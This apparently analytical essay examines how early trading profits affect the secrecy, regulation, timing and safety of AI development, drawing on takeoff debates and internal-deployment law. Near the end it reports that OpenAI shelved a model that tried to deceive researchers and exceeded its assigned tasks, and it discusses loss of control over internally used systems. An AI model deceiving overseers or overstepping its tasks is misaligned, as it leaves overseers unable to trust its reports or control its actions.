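A developer that avoids public markets can still have some of its finances disclosed in another company's filings. In May 2026, before Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft, SpaceX published its own S-1. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. SpaceX needed to tell its own investors about the deal, so anyone who read the filing could learn the size of one of Anthropic's largest expenses.

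Large chip purchases are hard to hide, and so is the electricity the chips use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a cluster the size of XTX's 25,000 chips draws about 35 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The building also needs approval and a grid connection. But an observer who finds the building can't tell whether the chips inside forecast share prices or train a general model. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company leaves even less trace, because the building and the power bill are in the cloud company's name.

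Outsiders can learn more about the purpose from staff movements. If several specialists in language models join a trading firm and stop publishing, competitors will guess that the firm is doing more than improving its price forecasts. People who leave also take knowledge with them. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, yet SSI's research has stayed private. This suggests that a small and loyal staff can keep a secret even after a prominent departure.

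Reports of share holdings would reveal little about an AI's trading. In the United States, an investment manager with at least $100 million in listed shares must report its holdings after each quarter. The ten-person firm, with $50 million, is below the limit. A larger firm would have to report, but a list of what it owned on the last day of March would reveal almost nothing about a program that buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon. The reports also leave out short sales (bets on a fall in price made by selling borrowed shares), although they include options that pay off if a share's price falls.

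Ethan Mollick suggested in 2024 that a hidden system might show up as losses among other traders. A trading edge does come out of other people's returns, but the losses would have to be enormous to stand out. A system that made $1 billion a year would take the equivalent of half a percent of the trading industry's roughly $200 billion in yearly revenue, and some of that would come from ordinary investors who wouldn't notice. Jane Street lost 15 times that $1 billion in one month of 2026, and the loss could be explained without a secret superintelligence.

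Market makers might notice first. Better-informed traders cost them money, so they watch for customers whose trades keep turning out well and offer those customers worse prices. On an anonymous exchange, they can see that somebody is well informed but not who. They also can't tell whether a machine, a clever analyst or an illegal tip is responsible.

All these signs depend on scale. A system that earns $1 million a year from rented computers could stay hidden indefinitely, while one that earns tens of billions would leave traces in several places. A small trading firm that makes an important discovery about general AI would be the hardest for outsiders to detect, because its knowledge would matter far more than its earnings or purchases.

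### Which laws reach internal deployment

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued that companies will usually use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this use had almost no governance of its own. Its main concern was that a company using its best system for AI research could lose control of the system, or gain a great deal of power, before anyone outside noticed. A program that trades shares doesn't fit that description unless its owners also use it for AI research, or use its profits to build a system that can do such research.

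California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover some internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. A developer has to pass three tests to count as large:

1. It has trained a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
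2. The training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
3. The developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The ten-person firm fails all three. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Renting a language model wouldn't bring the firm under the law, because the duties fall on whoever trained the model.

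XTX is a closer case. Its revenue is far above the limit, and 25,000 such chips could do the required number of operations in about four months. But a model that only forecasts prices is not a foundation model, however large, so XTX would be exempt even if it were in California.

Under the revenue test, SSI would not count as a large developer even if it trained the most powerful model in existence, because it has no revenue. It would have to report serious safety incidents, but would not have to publish a framework or send summaries of its internal risks. A laboratory with the same model and a profitable trading affiliate would face the full requirements, because the law counts the affiliate's revenue. Early profit can therefore bring a secretive general developer under rules that would not apply if it were funded entirely by investors.

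New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor might learn about internal systems that the public never sees. But both laws target developers of large general models, so they don't cover a narrow price forecaster either.

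The European Union's rules depend on whether a developer puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Its voluntary code of practice for meeting those rules calls for developers of the most powerful models to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code can therefore cover a model that a company uses only internally but plans to sell. A laboratory that never offers its model to anyone probably has no duties under the code, and neither does a trading firm with a narrow model.

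Financial regulators may know more about a firm that trades with AI than AI regulators do. Under European financial law, firms that trade by algorithm have to notify their regulator, which can ask them to describe their strategies. The regulator doesn't publish the answers, so it may know about a profitable program that no competitor has heard of.

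## How early profit affects the timing and care of deployment

A firm that keeps its program secret can decide for itself when the program is ready to trade. If it starts now, it earns money and finds out what its trades really cost, but the program may fail and competitors may copy it. If it waits, it can improve the program, but another firm may find the same opportunity first.

### A simple waiting problem

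Suppose the ten-person firm can start trading today or after six months of testing. The program would earn $1 million a year now, and testing would raise this to $1.2 million. It would also cut the chance of a serious fault, which would cost $4 million, from 10% to 2%. Other traders will find the same pattern in five years whatever the firm does, and the profit will then end. The firm can compare the two dates with a rough formula:

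expected gain = yearly profit × years of trading − chance of a fault × cost of the fault

Starting today is worth $4.6 million, which is five years' profit minus $400,000 for the possible fault. Waiting is worth $5.32 million, because the better program more than makes up for the lost half-year.

A rival can reverse this result. If there is a 25% chance that another firm finds the pattern during the six months and takes the whole profit, waiting is worth only $3.99 million. Starting immediately is better if that chance is above about 14%, even though the testing would be just as useful. Starting immediately is also better, even without a rival, if the pattern will be profitable only briefly, because the firm has less time to benefit from the improvements.

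| Situation | Start today | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Edge ends in five years, no rival | $4.60 million | $5.32 million |
| Edge ends in five years, 25% chance of losing it while waiting | $4.60 million | $3.99 million |
| Edge ends in one year, no rival | $0.60 million | $0.52 million |

Waiting can be more profitable even when the firm expects imitation. If competitors can learn the pattern only by watching the firm's trades for three years, those years start with the first trade. Waiting then delays the profitable period without shortening it, and is worth $3.52 million, compared with $2.6 million for starting today. The firm has more reason to hurry if it expects rivals to discover the pattern themselves than if it expects them to copy it.

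Trading also allows a compromise. The firm could start today with 1% of its money and keep testing, so that a fault would cost about $40,000 instead of $4 million. However, orders that small hardly move prices, so the firm would learn little about how much its full-sized orders would move them.

### When rivals choose their own dates

The rival in this example finds the pattern by chance, but a real competitor chooses when to start and tries to guess what the firm will do. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) compares what each of two firms gains by starting first, second or at the same time as the other.

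Suppose deploying first in December is worth $5 million and deploying second is worth $1 million. A firm that expects its rival to deploy in December will deploy in November, even if its less-tested program is then worth only $4.6 million. The rival would then prefer October. Each firm keeps choosing an earlier date until deploying first is worth no more than deploying second, and by then hurrying has cost the leader $4 million.

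Firms don't always rush, though. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019), the first firm to invest gets a temporary monopoly, but the second gets better information and lower costs. If the two firms are identical, there is no stable outcome in which both follow the same fixed plan. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds that competition can eliminate the value of waiting, but that some of it survives in certain cases. A firm gains nothing by investing early if this only provokes its rival to invest more too. Secretive trading firms would find such restraint difficult, because they often don't know who their rivals are or what those rivals have built.

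AI developers can also earn money before the race is over. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions. The teams split a fixed income from their intermediate products in proportion to their speed. If a team that skips precautions moves twice as fast as a careful one, it gets two-thirds of the income in every round, so early profit rewards carelessness from the first round as well as at the finish. If both teams skip precautions, each gets half the income, the same as if both were careful, but the danger is greater.

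But early income can also let a laboratory delay release. A laboratory with a steady trading profit can keep testing when one with six months of cash left would have to release something or close. High-Flyer's money may have given DeepSeek this freedom, at least for a while, by sparing it from investors who wanted a quick product.

The size of the prize also affects how carefully developers deploy AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. An ordinary trading edge is a small prize, since the loser can look for another. The first general intelligence could be an enormous prize, and a failure could hurt everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that deploys such a system without any safety research is almost certain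 to get a misaligned one, which pursues the wrong goals. More research improves the odds of alignment but gives a rival more time to deploy first.

### Kosoy's argument about trading

Vanessa Kosoy thought algorithmic trading was an especially realistic example of how AI could go wrong. She argued that a trading program can make money long before it has general intelligence, so a firm can enlarge it step by step while already profiting from it. The program might pass from below human ability to far above it without anyone planning the change.

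She also argued that no fixed level of performance is enough in trading, because a trading program has to be better than its competitors, while a program that translates contracts only has to avoid errors. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year, and a better model that costs $3 million a year would let one firm take $5 million of the other's profit. If only one firm buys it, that firm earns $12 million and the other earns $5 million. Each firm does better by buying the model whatever the other does, so both buy it and each ends up with $7 million.

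Even a firm without rivals might never decide it had enough money. Kosoy thought that if its owners did have a limit in mind, it would be so high that a program able to earn that much could already change the course of the world.

She also argues that a trading program benefits from detailed models of psychology, economics and technology, because prices depend on what people want, how governments behave and which inventions succeed. An AI would need the same knowledge to gain power over people.

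Finally, a trading program has an unusually simple goal, which can be little more than increasing a number such as a bank balance. The developer of a household robot, by contrast, has to teach it many things that people care about, and needs methods that make it behave well in unfamiliar situations. Kosoy thought that ordinary trial-and-error learning might be enough for a trading program, so its developers might scale it up without the safety mechanisms that other uses would require.

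The first and last points fit the practice of trading firms, which have made money from narrow programs for decades. Profit is easy to measure, but luck makes it hard to learn from.

XTX Markets expects diminishing returns from larger networks and more data to squeeze profit margins further, yet it is still spending heavily on computers. It appears to be in a race with other firms, but the money they are competing for is limited, and market impact limits how much a better forecast can earn. At some point, another improvement will cost more than the firm could gain by making it or lose by going without it.

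The idea that markets reward knowledge of the whole human world has less support so far. The most profitable programs look for small patterns that last from milliseconds to hours, and Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a language model's general ability and its trading returns. Kosoy's point applies better to a slow system that forecasts months ahead, since such forecasts depend more on understanding people and technology. It could also apply to the fast programs if a slow model designs them.

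### Whether a trading system could transform the world

One critic of Kosoy's argument replied that trading isn't the best use of a very powerful AI, because the owners could make more by starting a company around a revolutionary product. Tegmark's Omega Team reached the same conclusion.

In a later online discussion, one participant observed that a trading company can make money without a robust or reliable model, because it can limit the damage by letting the model control only part of its fund. The other participant couldn't see how a trading system would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought that could happen by accident only if the system became an almost all-knowing superintelligence while its developers still believed the possible losses were limited, and he considered both conditions unlikely.

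The reply was that a trading company might come to have the most capable AI in the world. Spending more on AI without regard to safety might then look profitable at every point before a catastrophe, whatever the researchers believed or noticed.

That argument is a good answer to anyone who expects falling profits to give a warning, but it assumes the company's lead without explaining it. The most capable models in late 2026 belong to companies that sell them, and trading firms mostly build price forecasters. A trading firm is more likely to contribute to general AI by paying for a separate laboratory, as High-Flyer did. The laboratory's models then have to satisfy users who want more than money, so Kosoy's point about the simple goal no longer applies.

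### Who pays when a program fails

A trading firm loses its own money when its program makes a bad trade, so it has good reason to test the program and limit the size of its bets. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 Bank of England speech, Hall asks whether a tiny price movement could turn a trading program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", just as a change too small for people to see could make a neural network mistake a picture of a panda for a gibbon. He found that trading firms share many of the regulator's concerns because such failures would hurt their performance, and that they are cautious about letting deep-learning programs trade on their own.

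This caution protects outsiders only when their losses and the firm's come from the same fault. In the example of a one-year edge, the firm gains $80,000 by starting today instead of waiting. Suppose a serious fault would also cost other people $10 million. Their expected loss is $1 million if the firm starts today and $200,000 if it waits. Waiting would be better overall, but the firm still starts today unless somebody makes it pay for the damage.

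A program can also work exactly as its owner wants while harming others in ways that don't appear in the owner's accounts. Goldstein (2026) describes his work with Dou and Ji on trading programs that learn to compete less aggressively with each other. He says that when these programs earn high profits, other traders find it harder to buy or sell without moving the price, and prices contain less information about what assets are worth.

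Companies that sell AI have to think about at least some of the people it affects. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which would not be profitable. Even a seller with no legal liability may have a reason to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a developer charges other firms for access to its model but bears none of the direct cost or reputational damage of accidents. Its customers bear both, leaving them less to pay for access. If a safer model saves a customer $2 million a year, the developer can hope to collect part of that in higher fees.

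The ten-person firm has no such customers, so a seller has more reason to be careful than a trader does. But this incentive protects people whose losses affect the seller's prices, and it may do little for bystanders who buy nothing.

### Christiano on profit and gradual progress

If weak systems make money, investors have a reason to pay for slightly better ones. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made this part of his case for gradual progress. He argued that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the real thing, and he thought that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world.

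Christiano argues that if an AI able to take over the world costs $100 billion to train, someone could have spent $50 billion on a weaker system six months earlier and collected "6 months of absurd profits". The same reasoning applies to still weaker systems before that. By the time anyone can build the most powerful system, many companies should already be spending large sums on similar technology, which leaves less room for one project to jump ahead.

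Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy is growing far more slowly, so the prediction remains untested.

His expectations about investment have been more accurate. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online debate, he expected AI to attract trillions of dollars, largely in hope of future profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached valuations in the hundreds of billions or more without a steady profit. But revenue has grown less smoothly than he guessed. He suggested that income from coding models might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million in 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew roughly twelvefold in one year, although the company sells much more than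 coding help.

Yudkowsky doubted that regulation would let AI earn so much. He said designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly matter when permission to sell it takes years. But he said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as coding. Trading is closely regulated, but a firm doesn't need new approval each time its forecasts improve, so a better program can start earning almost at once.

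Christiano's argument also fits markets less well because he expects weak systems to attract investment, and investors can respond only to profits they know about. If a secret trading program makes its owners rich, rivals won't copy it or bid up the price of the chips it uses. Outsiders might then see a sudden jump even though the owners saw steady progress. Because trading profits are limited, a very large jump is unlikely unless the owners discover something that money alone can't buy.

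### Hanson and Yudkowsky on one firm pulling ahead

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool asked investors to believe in a sudden jump of this kind, with its tools improving one another in a closed cycle. Hanson wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had greatly changed the growth of the world economy (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones from a large community.

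If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, the company now resembles UberTool in that respect. But Anthropic could show the investors who bought its shares a long record of sales, which UberTool would mostly have lacked. Yudkowsky commented in 2008 that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in such a tool would not talk that way. Anthropic's share offering suggests that a company can pursue self-improving AI while also attending to its finances.

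Yudkowsky expected a fast and local jump. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which one AI becomes "way the hell smarter than anything else around" over weeks or hours. An almost finished version may exist beforehand without earning anything. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he compared this with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which had not quite been able to do so an hour earlier. He accepted that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the jump, but he didn't think those profits would make the outcome any safer.

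No such jump had happened by late 2026. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and AI speeds up programming and mathematics but has not surpassed human researchers in a matter of weeks. This is closer to what Hanson and Christiano expected, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who thought business might look normal until shortly before the end. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

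AI's abilities can also improve sharply well before the income from it does. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano initially put the chance below 4%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had said this could happen well before AI had a massive economic effect, so the result counts more against his forecast of when it would happen than against his argument about profit.

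*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Yudkowsky thought a mind of about human intelligence could perhaps run on a desktop computer from 1996. If so, a ten-person firm could pay for all the hardware with a small trading profit, and would only need to discover how to build such a mind. But progress since 2012 has depended heavily on increasing computing power, as Hanson's view would suggest, and the amount needed soon exceeded what a small firm's profit can buy.

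### How much early profit speeds things up

Profitable weak systems can speed up progress by earning money for computers and by doing some of the research. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* combines both in effective computing power, which rises when developers buy more chips or find more efficient methods. Its best guess is that training a general intelligence takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. The work of systems between those two points shortens the wait for general intelligence.

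At a growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would cross this gap in about 5.7 years. If early income raised the rate to tenfold, they would cross it in four. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that two well-known forecasts had underestimated the yearly growth of effective computing power. That growth comes from cheaper chips and better methods as well as investors' willingness to spend, so profit can't account for all of it.

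Trading has probably contributed little to this acceleration directly, since Anthropic's spending commitments alone are more than four times the trading industry's yearly revenue. Income from products, and the hope of more, explains far more of the spending.

### Open sale and quiet use

When a company sells a weak AI system, other people can find the system's faults while the damage is still small. Customers discover that it invents facts, criminals try to misuse it, and governments learn what they may need to regulate. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this kind of gradual progress on the grounds that time during the takeoff, when people have powerful systems to study, is more valuable than time beforehand. It might therefore be worth starting the takeoff sooner if its later stages then happen more slowly.

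A firm that trades privately with an AI can profit without the public learning how the AI behaves. If a ten-person firm's program behaves strangely for a week, the firm may fix it and tell nobody. The public misses little when the program only forecasts prices, because its faults reveal little about general AI. It would miss much more if a laboratory traded with an advanced general model and released nothing.

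Yudkowsky thinks governments had plenty of warning about the COVID-19 pandemic and still approved vaccines slowly and built too few factories, which is a reason not to expect too much from public experience with weak AI. Using a weak AI every day may also make people worry too little about the next one.

When firms use AI quietly, it is harder for competitors to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can be sure that the other has kept to it.

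*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm deploys its internal capabilities after a delay, and that they start to earn money, create risk and become visible to others only then. This reasonably describes a firm that sells its models, but a firm that uses its AI to trade in markets can start to earn money and create risk before its rivals can see those capabilities.

### Delayed and limited releases

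Developers don't always release a model as soon as they could sell it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

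The decision probably cost OpenAI money. If a month's delay cut that month's revenue by only 5%, the loss would be about $170 million. But the conflict between profit and safety was limited, because a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, and Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched three other models that same month. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is good evidence that safety problems can stop a planned launch, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals took its customers.

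In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it was worried about misuse. It had no commercial product at the time, so the delay cost it little income.

A developer can also release a model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for a model that helps both attackers and defenders, for example by finding faults in software. The developer first decides when each side gets access, and then the two sides compete. If both get the model at once, the defenders may have to work harder just to stay as secure as they were. If the defenders get it first, they can repair some of the faults before attackers start looking. A longer head start protects more people but costs the developer more in delayed sales, so its best choice is to give defenders a limited head start.

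The benefit of a delay depends on how the developer uses it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer that has a 12-month lead, pauses, and moves its research computers to safety work. In its example, safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. The developer might do better to pause later, when stronger models can help with the research and its findings have less time to become outdated. But this leaves the earlier period less protected, so postponing the pause is worthwhile only if the later gains outweigh that loss.

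Almost all the known delays come from companies whose customers were waiting for a product. A trading firm that postpones a program because it seems unsafe has no product launch to cancel and no reason to tell anyone.
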